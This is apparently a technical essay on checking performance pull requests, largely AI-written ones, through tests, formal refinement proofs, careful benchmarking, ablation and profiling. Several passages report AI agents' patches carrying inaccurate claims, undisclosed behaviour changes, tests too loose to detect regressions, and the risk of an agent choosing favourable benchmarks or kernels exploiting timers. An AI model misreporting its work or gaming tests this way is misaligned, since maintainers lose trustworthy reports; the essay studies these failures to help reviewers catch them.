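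Testing with random inputs makes poor use of the explanation, though. Suppose a patch replaces a linear search with a binary search, with the description "Results are identical because the keys are sorted."

```python
def find_base(keys, target):
    for i, key in enumerate(keys):
        if key == target:
            return i
    return -1

def find_head(keys, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(keys) - 1
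    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if keys[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if keys[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

On `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]`, the two functions agree for every target. A tester who generated only lists like this would never see a difference. The next test should break the condition after the word "because" by using an unsorted list, such as `[40, 10, 30, 20, 50]`. To find 10, the head starts in the middle, at 30. Because 10 is smaller, it discards the right half and checks 40. Since 10 is smaller again and nothing is left of 40, the head returns −1. The base returns 1, the position of 10. The head finds only 30 and 50 in this list, so a test that looked up one of its keys at random would still pass two times in five.

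The description's author promised identical results only for sorted keys, so this input doesn't refute the description. It does show that the patch depends on sorted keys, and the reviewer has to find out whether callers supply them. One way is to add a temporary line that stops the program when the keys are out of order, then run the test suite and the application. In java-util, a binary search missed keys inserted in descending order. The library's documentation, Cedar Software's *Class CompactMap.CompactMapComparator*, lists reverse ordering among the supported options, so a reviewer who read it would have had reason to check for descending keys.

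The reviewer should also test inputs that meet the condition but are unusual in other ways. The list `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` is sorted, but for the key 20 the base returns 1 and the head returns 2. The description is therefore false as written, and its condition should have been "sorted and all different". Random testing could easily miss this. If a fuzzer draws five keys from a million possible values, about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so 2,000 lists have about a 2% chance of including one. Drawing the keys from only five values produces a repeat in 96% of lists.

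Some conditions can't practically be tested. In *(coll) TreeMap.buildFromSorted midpoint calculation*, Buchholz passes on a report that Java's own TreeMap computed a midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`. Java's standard integers have a maximum of 2,147,483,647, so if `lo` is 1.2 billion and `hi` is 1.3 billion, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the midpoint is negative too. The proposed correction, `(lo + hi) >>> 1`, avoids this by treating the sum as unsigned. A test would need a collection of more than a billion entries to expose the error. The Python example above is safe because Python's integers don't overflow.

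Functions in a large project often take complicated objects that a simple fuzzer can't construct, but language models can help. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes PatchDiff, which asks a model to write tests that distinguish two patched versions of a function and to repair tests that fail on both. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) presents a similar tool, ProbeGen, which can also work where a project has no unit tests. Nobody has to trust the model's understanding of the code, because running a test on both versions shows whether they behave differently on it.

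Qi and colleagues used generated tests in this way to find the 14 undisclosed changes in behaviour. Several appear only at a boundary. For instance, the patched elics library stops with an error when a program registers its 32nd component type, so a test with five types would pass. Among the rejected fixes, an optimisation of cal.com's time-zone handling returned only half the available time slots for one time zone. When a description mentions time zones, a reviewer should test several of them.

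### What an attached test can show

Most tests in a performance PR check that the results are still right, and they catch bad patches. When Sarıkayak and colleagues had models write each SWE-Opt patch in a single attempt, the best model's patches passed the correctness tests 79% of the time and the worst model's 19%. But passing such tests is not evidence that a patch improves performance. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares models' correct patches for the same bugs, and the model that fixed the most bugs ranked only third for patch efficiency.

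A test of the improvement should fail on the base and pass on the head. A project can check this automatically by copying the PR's test files onto the base and running them. Qi and colleagues ran the tests from their 30 merged fixes on the base. The tests ran in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed unchanged, so they would pass with or without the patch. Only 2 of the 30 sets of tests failed on the base for a performance reason.

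Tests that appear to measure performance can have the same flaw. In rsbuild, Copilot rewrote a function that finds the common parent folder of a list of paths, and added a test requiring it to process 100 paths in less than 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds. The limit was more than 2,000 times that, so the test passed on both versions and would still pass if a later change made the function a thousand times slower.

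Devin's test in cal.com is better. It builds up to 2,000 date ranges and requires the function to finish within 2 seconds. The PR reports a runtime of about 6 seconds before the change and 70 milliseconds after, so the test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as intended. It would catch a return to the old loop, but the new code could become 28 times slower before the test failed. A reviewer suggested a limit of 1 second, which still allows a 14-fold slowdown. A limit of about 0.65 seconds would be roughly nine times the new runtime and one-ninth of the old one.

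A test that counts operations needs no time limit, and its result doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. In gitbutler, a program for working with code branches, each branch on the page looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot added a service that stores both for 30 seconds. The test calls the service for the name twice and checks that the underlying setting is read only once. This shows that the service caches, but not that the page makes fewer lookups, because the test never displays a list of branches. A test that displayed 20 branches and counted lookups would find 40 before the patch and, if the patch worked as intended, 2 after it. The maintainer closed the PR because the project's query system already had caching built in, which no test of the new service could have revealed.

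A test that fails on the base doesn't prove that the old code had a performance problem. The gitbutler test would fail there because the service it calls doesn't exist in the base. The tests for nine other merged fixes also didn't pass on the base, for reasons unrelated to performance. A reviewer has to read the error message and confirm that the test failed because the old code was too slow or did too much work.

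A test that asserts something about performance doesn't guarantee a speed-up. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 3 of the 9 merged fixes with such a test delivered their speed-ups, compared with 15 of the 21 without one. With so few fixes, the difference could be due to chance.

### Rounding, threads, caches and undefined behaviour

Comparing outputs is harder when a correct program can give more than one answer. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so a patch that merely adds numbers in a different order fails an exact comparison. Testers therefore allow a small difference between the base's result b and the head's result h, usually by requiring

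|b − h| ≤ a + r·|b|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. The project should fix both before running the test, or the temptation is to raise them until the patch passes. A relative tolerance of one in a million would easily reject numbagg's covariance, with its relative error of 0.13, but only if the test data had the large offset that causes the error. "Mathematically equivalent" in a description calls for such data. If the versions differ slightly, a slow high-precision calculation can show which is closer to the truth, and it may not be the base.

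About 10% of the agents' fixes that Qi and colleagues surveyed mainly change how a program does several things at once. Each run of such a program follows only one of many possible orders of events. Suppose a patch removes a lock "because only one thread updates the counter". The obvious test is to let several threads update it. If two threads both read 5 and both write 6, the counter has lost an update. But if this happens in one run in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 runs will all miss it. Adding a short delay between reading and writing makes a lost update more likely to occur during the test.

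Caching is the most common kind of fix in the survey, at 20%. Testing single requests can miss stale values, so the test has to read a value, change it and read it again. In one unmerged cal.com PR, Devin cached the results of two lookups for the availability page for an hour. Unless something clears the cache when a user edits their schedule, the page could show the old schedule until the cache expires. In gitbutler, a user's old name could remain in the cache for up to 30 seconds if they change it outside the program, but changes made through the new service clear the cached value. The description of a cache should state what makes an entry invalid, so that each condition can be tested.

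Undefined behaviour also complicates comparisons between base and head. C doesn't define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so a compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with "true", although on most processors the sum would wrap round at the largest integer and make the comparison false. Base and head can therefore agree with one compiler setting and disagree with another. A disagreement on such an input doesn't show that the patch is wrong, because the base had no defined result for the patch to preserve.

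### Proving that two versions agree

Compiler developers often face this problem, and their alternative to testing is translation validation, which compares one program before and after a transformation and tries to prove that the new version is an acceptable replacement for the old. This requires proving that the compiler is right about that one program, rather than about every program. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) traces the idea to Pnueli and colleagues, who validated a program translated from the language Signal into C. The same method fits a performance patch, with the base as the old version and the head as the new.

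The relation to prove is called refinement. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it for LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which the compiler optimises code before producing machine instructions. The head refines the base if three conditions hold for every input:

- If the base immediately does something undefined, such as dividing by zero, the head may do anything.
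- If the base returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value, the head may return anything but must not itself do something immediately undefined.
- If the base returns an ordinary value, the head must return the same value, again without undefined behaviour.

For code with no undefined behaviour, this reduces to plain equality of results.

Alive2, the standard tool for LLVM, translates both functions into logical formulas and has a solver search for an input that violates refinement. The developer can run any counterexample it finds, and if none exists, the transformation is correct within the tool's bounds. Those bounds are fairly tight. Alive2 handles one fixed integer size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. It also unrolls loops a fixed number of times. With a bound of eight, it could compare the two search functions above only on lists that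 the old scan finishes within eight steps. The solver can also run out of time on long or arithmetically complex code.

Liao and colleagues' own tool, Trivet, uses the proof assistant Lean. Lean proofs can cover all integer sizes and any number of loop iterations, but they normally have to be written by an expert, so Trivet uses a language model instead. An ordinary program first splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise, and proves the routine ones. The model tries to prove the rest, while a parallel branch prompts it for a counterexample. Lean checks whatever the model produces, rejects wrong proofs, and returns its errors for another attempt. Failed attempts add time and expense.

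Given 74 valid and 74 invalid transformations, Trivet proved all the valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. Alive2 validated 20 of the 30 valid transformations within its scope (fixed integer sizes and no loops) and timed out on the other 10. Trivet's result is also narrow, since it covers only fragments of compiler code and a restricted class of loops. Whole programs are harder to validate. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode* cites an earlier effort to validate a compiled operating-system kernel. At a low optimisation level, all functions passed except three with nested loops, but at a higher level only 145 of 225 passed, and the researchers had to edit the kernel's source code by hand.

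In Trivet, the model writes the proofs but not the optimisations. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) is closer to a reviewer's situation because its agents write new optimisations for LLVM itself. The usual LLVM tests compare the optimised code with a reference text, and would reject `add b, a` where the reference has `add a, b`. The researchers used Alive2 instead, so an agent could pass with any correct rewrite. Most pull requests have no comparable check. A patch to a web application may depend on a database, a network and the clock, and someone would have to describe all of them in logic before proving anything about the patch. Proof is more realistic for small, self-contained functions, especially where the risk lies in rare values, such as those that make the midpoint calculation overflow.

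A proof also holds only under its assumptions. Liao and colleagues write a transformation as

PRE ⊨ LHS ⇒ RHS,

which means that the new code (RHS) may replace the old (LHS) whenever the precondition PRE is true. In the search example, PRE is "the keys are sorted and all different". A prover could establish that the two functions agree under that condition, and java-util's users would still lose their keys, because the map didn't meet it. Whoever reviews the proof has to compare its precondition with the one in the PR's description and with what the callers do.

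A proof of equivalence also doesn't show which version is faster. If two versions never do anything undefined, the same proof works in both directions, so it would equally support a patch that replaced the binary search with the scan. The researchers who tested agents on LLVM therefore used a separate tool, llvm-mca, to estimate the processor cycles and internal operations that each version needs. A proof can also hold when the author's reasons for the patch are wrong. For lists of strings, one could prove that the new `unique()` returns exactly what the old one did, and the claim that the set saves memory would still be false.

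## Checking the speed and its cause by measurement and profiling

Testing a speed claim requires timing the program with and without the patch, but the times also depend on things outside the patch, such as where the program sits in memory.

### Why one timing proves little

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, measured how much such details matter. They compared two optimisation levels of the C compiler gcc, O2 and O3, on 12 standard benchmark programs. For one of these, perlbench, they tried 33 link orders (the order in which the linker joins the compiled files into one program). Depending on the order, the program's speed with O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 times its speed with O2. (Another passage in the paper implies a slightly narrower range, 0.93 to 1.08.) They also lengthened an environment variable that the programs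 never used. For the program lbm, this alone moved the ratio between 0.88 and 1.09.

Both changes shift code or data in memory, which affects how well they fit the processor's caches and other internal structures. Repeating the benchmark in the same set-up doesn't remove the effect. Mytkowicz and colleagues ran each version five times in each set-up and got nearly the same ratio every time. A developer who tried only one link order could therefore measure a 7% slowdown precisely and still be wrong about the optimisation.

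Most programs were less sensitive to link order, with a median spread of 0.02 on the newer of the two real processors tested. Both processors are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a claimed 5% gain in a compiled program needs more than one build to support it, unlike a claimed 85-fold gain.

Times also vary from run to run. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) lists several causes in Java, including thread scheduling, garbage collection (the automatic freeing of unused memory) and the timing of compilation, which happens while the program runs. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper showed that reporting the best run, or the mean of a few runs, can reverse a comparison. Suppose the base takes 9, 11, 11, 11 and 11 seconds and the head takes 10 seconds every time. Comparing the best runs favors the base, although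 the head is faster in four runs out of five.

Rented cloud machines can be worse. Laaber and colleagues (2019), whose results Qi and colleagues summarise, measured coefficients of variation from 0.03% to more than 100%. This coefficient, c, is the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean. If someone runs each version n times, the measured ratio has a 95% margin of error of very roughly

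±1.96 · c · √(2/n).

With c = 5% and 12 runs per version, the margin is about 4%, which is small enough to confirm a 10% gain. With c = 20%, the margin is about 16%, and reducing it to 5% would take about 123 runs per version. With c = 100%, a 5% margin would take about 3,000 runs per version. A "median of 20 runs" is therefore of little use unless the author also reports how much the runs varied.

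The order of the runs can also affect the results, because one run can leave a full cache, a rearranged disk or a hot processor for the next. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues ran the same processor and memory benchmarks in a fixed order and in random orders, collecting nearly 2.3 million measurements from over 1,700 servers. The order could bias a result by 50% or more, and could have changed the conclusion in 72% of cases. They also examined the published code of 56 systems papers and found none that randomised the order.

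### A protocol for the speed claim

These results suggest a procedure that a reviewer, or a project's test server, can follow:

1. Write down the workload, the machine and the claimed ratio before running anything.
2. Build base and head with the same compiler and settings.
3. Time the base against a second copy of itself, to see how far from 1 the ratio strays when nothing has changed.
4. Time base and head at three input sizes or more, including the size in the claim.
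5. Alternate the versions in the order base, head, head, base, until each has run at least 12 times at each size.
6. Report the ratio with a confidence interval for each size, and peak memory beside it.

Running the versions in the order base, head, head, base cancels a steady drift in run time. Suppose the processor warms up and each run takes one second longer than the one before, so four runs take 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra seconds. In the order base, base, head, head, the head appears two seconds slower on average. In the order base, head, head, base, each version gets three extra seconds in total. This doesn't help if one version leaves something behind that speeds up the other, such as a file loaded into memory. The tester then has to reset the machine between runs or randomise the order.

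Qi and colleagues re-ran merged fixes in this alternating order and computed the confidence interval by bootstrapping. The estimated speedup is the median base time divided by the median head time. A script draws 12 values at random from the 12 base times, allowing repeats, does the same for the head times, and computes the ratio again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If a PR claims a 1.5× speedup and the interval runs from 1.28 to 1.36, the patch speeds up this workload, but by less than claimed. If the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.09, the claim is also false for this workload, and the measurements don't show whether the patch helps.

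This interval covers only the variation between runs, not the effects of memory layout. For small gains in compiled programs, Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring in many set-ups. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 set-ups, and estimated the O3 speed-up at 1.007 ± 0.003. In a single set-up, they could have measured anything from a clear loss to a 10% gain.

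Programs that compile code as they run also need a warm-up of untimed runs before measurement starts. The usual warm-up may be too short. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Traini and colleagues of 586 Java benchmarks, many of which did not reach a steady speed within the warm-up their developers had configured.

Zhang and colleagues measured memory because making code faster often takes more of it. They reset the GPU's record of peak memory before running each kernel and read it afterwards. Of the correct kernels written by GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, 28% had higher peak memory use than the PyTorch version. A user whose GPU memory is nearly full may be unable to run such a kernel, however fast it is.

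Benchmarks for GPU kernels take more precautions, because the code under test may exploit the timer. Lin and colleagues run each kernel 10 times untimed and then 50 times timed, and do this in three trials. Before every timed run, they clear the GPU's second-level cache and copy the inputs to new addresses, so that a kernel can't run faster by reusing data left over from the previous run. They also fix the processor's clock speed and run one benchmark at a time. Some of this suits ordinary pull requests, but a cleared cache isn't always realistic. A web server that answers similar requests all day will usually find its data in the cache, so its time with a full cache is more useful.

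Lin and colleagues also use the roofline model to compute the shortest time the hardware allows. If a kernel has to move 8 gigabytes on a GPU that moves 8 terabytes per second, it needs at least a millisecond. They inspect a kernel whose measured time is below this limit, because it may have skipped work or done work that the timer missed. Such a time isn't proof of cheating, because their tool derives the limit from the sizes of the inputs and ignores their values, so a legitimate shortcut that depends on the values could also run faster than the limit.

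### Removing one edit at a time

A well-measured speed-up doesn't confirm the reason given for it, because a patch like the one in cosh can be faster without containing the change described as the cause. If the patch does contain that change, the reviewer can test how much it contributes by ablation, which means removing that part of the patch and measuring again.

Suppose a patch makes two edits. Edit A reuses a memory buffer, and edit B stops the program from reading the same file twice. The description reads, "The program is almost twice as fast because it reuses the buffer." The first row of this table gives invented timings for the four possible versions, and the other rows cover two other patches.

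| Patch | Neither edit (base) | A only | B only | Both (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer and file | 100 ms | 98 ms | 52 ms | 51 ms |
| Edits that need each other | 100 ms | 103 ms | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| Edits that overlap | 100 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |

The first patch's speed claim is true, since 100/51 is about 1.96, but its mechanism claim is false. Reusing the buffer accounts for only 2 ms of the 49 ms total saving when measured by itself, and 1 ms once the file edit is in place. Those 1 or 2 ms may be noise, in which case the maintainer should drop edit A and keep the simpler code. A reviewer who had timed only base and head would have accepted the explanation, and the project might then have added buffers elsewhere for no benefit.

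In the second patch, edit A adds a cache, and edit B removes the time of day from the label under which the cache stores each result. Edit A alone adds 3 ms and saves nothing, because no two requests match when the label includes the time. Without the cache, edit B has no effect. Removing either edit from the finished patch loses the whole gain of about 50 ms, so someone who ran only that test might credit each edit with the full 50 ms and count the gain twice. The accurate explanation is that the gain requires both edits.

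The third patch has the opposite problem. Edit A stores the result of a slow function, and edit B deletes the loop that called it repeatedly. Either is enough. Removing just one from the finished patch changes nothing, which could suggest that neither matters. One number separates the three cases:

I = T(both) − T(A only) − T(B only) + T(neither).

It is 1 ms for the first patch, −53 ms for the second and 50 ms for the third. A value near zero means that the two savings add up. A large negative value means that the edits depend on each other, and a large positive value means that they do the same job.

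A patch with k edits has 2^k possible versions, so testing every combination of five edits requires 32. To test one mechanism claim, the reviewer needs only two versions besides the base and the head, however many edits the patch has. One is the base with the credited edit added, and the other is the head with that edit removed. If one edit depends on another, for example because it calls a function the other introduces, the two have to count as one. Each partial version must also return the right results, or it may be fast because it skips work. In a compiled program, removing a few lines shifts the rest of the code in memory, so a difference of 1 or 2% may come from the layout rather than the edit.

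### Testing the cause behind the edit

Ablation shows which edit matters but not how it works. To test a proposed cause, Mytkowicz and colleagues change it while disturbing as little else as possible, measure again, and check whether the effect changes as expected.

They tried it on their own explanation of the environment-variable result. They believed that a longer variable moved the program's stack, the area of memory that holds the local variables of running functions, and that the new position changed the speed. So they forced the stack to start at the same address every time and varied the environment as before. For every program except perlbench, the O3 speed-up stopped changing, which supports the explanation. They found that perlbench copies the environment into another area of memory, the heap, when it starts, which also moves other data. When they fixed the heap's position too,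 most of the variation disappeared.

The experts' first explanation was plausible and correct for every other program. Only the intervention showed that it was incomplete for perlbench. The same method works on a patch. If `unique()` is faster because the old scan's running time grows with the square of the list's length, longer lists should increase the speed-up ratio. If the cause is a batched database write elsewhere in the patch, longer lists shouldn't increase the ratio.

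### Comparing profiles before and after

An explanation of why code is faster usually implies that some measurement besides running time should also change. If a patch merges database queries, the database's log should contain fewer of them. If it reuses memory, the program should allocate less. If it arranges data so that more of it fits in the cache, the processor should record fewer cache misses, which are attempts to read data that isn't in the cache. Measuring memory use would disprove the claim that the set in `unique()` saves memory.

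Before looking at the profile, a patch's author should name the event counter they expect to change. To find the low-level cause of their stack effect, Mytkowicz and colleagues recorded 340 kinds of processor event in perlbench's fastest and slowest environments. Forty-two of them differed by more than 25%, so an author could have built a explanation around any of those. One event, in which a read from memory has to wait for an earlier write, had become ten times as frequent, and they consider it the probable cause. They couldn't confirm this because the processor could not report which lines of code had triggered the event.

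A counter can also change as predicted without the program getting faster. GPT-5.5's kernels for single operations used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, but on average ran at 0.90 times PyTorch's speed. As they point out, using less memory makes a program faster only if it was waiting for memory. The reviewer therefore needs both the counter reading and the running time, and preferably an ablation that links them.

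In *When a Faster Kernel Doesn't Speed Up Serving*, Chen, Wang and Fang (2026) give a detailed example from AMD, a GPU maker. They changed the format in which a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. This halved the data that the kernel reading those results had to fetch, and the kernel's time per call fell by 34%, from 0.190 ms to 0.125 ms. However, total GPU time for the whole workload rose by 0.08%.

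The kernel had accounted for only about 0.02% of GPU time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast version would have made no visible difference. The faster kernel saved 94 ms out of about 1.2 million, but the new format added work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues compared profiles from before and after the change and found two kinds of event that occurred only in the new version. One converted 8-bit numbers back to 16 bits because another kernel couldn't read the short format, and the other converted new results to 8 bits for storage. Together they took 8,594 ms, about 91 times what the faster kernel saved. A profile of the new version alone would have listed these events as ordinary copying. The AMD team used a language model to suggest what the events were, but accepted a suggestion only after finding the source code that produced them.

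The two profiles may also cover different amounts of work. Chen and colleagues count savings of 7,633 ms in the existing kinds of work, but the new version made about 1% fewer calls to most of the large kernels. Per call, the two most time-consuming kinds of work were slightly slower than before. With each kind of work scaled to the same number of calls, the new format is about 1% slower overall. This correction is rough because calls can differ in size, but it shows why two profiles need the same workload. The main finding still holds, because the conversions never occur in the old version. Chen and colleagues plan to remove the conversions and profile again, an ablation that would show how much of the 8,594 ms they recover.

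### Slowing everything else down

An ordinary profile of a program that does several things at once can be misleading even if every number in it is right. Suppose a job has two threads and ends when both have finished. Thread 1 spends 10 seconds compressing data, and thread 2 spends 9 seconds parsing text. Even an instant parser would not make the job finish sooner, because the job would still wait for the compression. But the profile attributes 47% of the processor time to parsing, which makes the parser look worth optimising.

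Curtsinger and Berger (2015) built a profiler called Coz that estimates how much faster a program would run if a given line were sped up, a method they call causal profiling. Coz can't speed up the line itself, so it briefly pauses the other threads each time the line runs, which makes the line faster relative to the rest of the program. At the end, it subtracts the pauses from the total running time.

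To predict the gain from doubling the parser's speed, the tool pauses thread 1 for half a second for every second of parsing, or 4.5 seconds in all. Thread 1 then finishes after 14.5 seconds. Subtracting the pauses leaves 10 seconds, so the predicted gain is zero. To predict the gain from doubling the compressor's speed, the tool pauses thread 2 for a total of 5 seconds. Thread 2 then finishes after 14 seconds, and subtracting the pauses leaves 9. The job would take 9 seconds instead of 10, a gain of only 1 second, because it would then have to wait for the parser.

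A reviewer could run such a tool on the base to test a description that attributes the speedup to a faster parser. If the tool predicts no gain from speeding up the parser but the head is still faster, something else in the patch is probably responsible. The method estimates the effect of running the same code faster, but many patches do something different. A new data structure may also change how much memory the other threads have to compete for, and pausing threads does not simulate that effect.

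### An explanation that can be checked

All these checks are easier if the author says in advance what they should find. For the patch to `unique()`, the explanation could include:

> On the import benchmark, which uses 50,000 lists of 100 different names each, `unique()` should run 4 to 6 times as fast and the whole import 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Equality tests between names should fall from 4,950 per list to almost none, and peak memory should rise slightly. No gain is expected for lists of 100 names that contain only three different names.

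Each line can turn out to be false. The second is false if the confidence interval lies entirely outside the stated range. That range has to be narrow, because almost any result would be consistent with "faster". A reviewer can check the third line by replacing the names with test objects that count how often Python compares them.

The last line is the least common in real descriptions and may be the most useful. If the import still runs 1.4 times faster on lists where the set can save almost no work, the gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a batched write that the description left out. Users who won't benefit, such as those with very small maps in java-util, can also learn that from this line.

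An agent has often run its benchmark before it writes the description, so its "prediction" may be copied from the result. The project can avoid this by choosing a list size that the description doesn't mention. If the stated cause is correct, the ratio for `unique()` should be clearly higher for lists of 200 names than for lists of 100, but no more than double. An author who understands why the patch works can predict this without measuring it.

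### What exists, and what it costs

Among the systems tested in 2025 and 2026, KEET, by Davis and colleagues, seems to come closest, because it uses profiles to check hypotheses written from the source code. It is also prompted to cite the profile behind each finding, so a person can trace it. But KEET explains the performance of one existing kernel, not the difference between base and head. It isn't required to predict a speed-up ratio or to name inputs that should show no gain.

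Sehgal and colleagues chose their expected signals in advance, but the PRs they checked contained no such predictions. Whether agents can make these predictions accurately about their own patches remains to be tested. Other work suggests that measuring helps agents write better patches. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Garg and colleagues in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs in .NET programs rose from 3% to 20% when it benchmarked its own fixes, but that rate doesn't measure whether the agent's explanations were accurate.

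Measurement time depends mostly on how long the program runs. Running base and head 12 times each at three sizes takes 72 runs, and the two extra versions for an ablation double that to 144. For the import benchmark, 12 runs of each version at full size take about three and a half minutes. Large projects can take much longer. Qi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Laaber and Leitner of ten Java and Go projects whose performance test suites took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours. Running the slowest suite 12 times on each version would take almost nine days, so a project like that would have to choose a few benchmarks that exercise the changed code.

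### Where the checks fail

Some workloads exist only in production. For example, whether a cache helps depends on how often real users repeat a request, so an invented workload can make the same cache look excellent or useless. To test such patches, a project can replay recorded traffic, or run the patched version on a few randomly chosen servers and compare them with the rest. The patch description can state which production figure should change and by how much, but the maintainer can check this only after accepting the patch, at least on trial.

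Results also depend on the hardware. The fastest link order for perlbench on one of the processors Mytkowicz and colleagues tested was not the fastest on the other. A maintainer without a particular GPU can't check a kernel written for it. Counts of queries or allocations mostly carry over between machines, but cache misses and times do not. Even on the right machine, it may be impossible to confirm why the speed changed. Mytkowicz and colleagues suspected that link order affected a component that stores short loops inside the processor, but they could not test this because Intel provided neither a counter for the component nor a way to switch it off.

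When a patch speeds up code in several ways at once, ablation and profiling may both fail to show how much each change contributed. A patch that rewrites a whole module may not divide into edits that work separately. Its profile may show fewer instructions, allocations and cache misses, all consistent with the patch's description, but a reviewer can't remove any one of these improvements to measure its effect. The explanation should then say that the new module is faster on the stated workload and mark the suggested causes as untested. A maintainer who needs to know more can ask for the patch in smaller pieces.

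The most difficult case is when the same agent writes both the claim and the test. It can choose the one input size at which its patch is faster, or write a benchmark that runs little besides the changed code. Even without intending to mislead, an agent that misunderstands the program will repeat the mistake in both its description and its benchmark, so the two will agree. Rerunning the agent's script only confirms that its result is repeatable.

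Someone else therefore has to supply part of the test. A maintainer could pick the input sizes or use a benchmark already in the project before the patch. A second agent that hasn't read the description could write the workload, as in Sehgal and colleagues' study. But if both agents run on the same model, the second may make the same mistake as the first.
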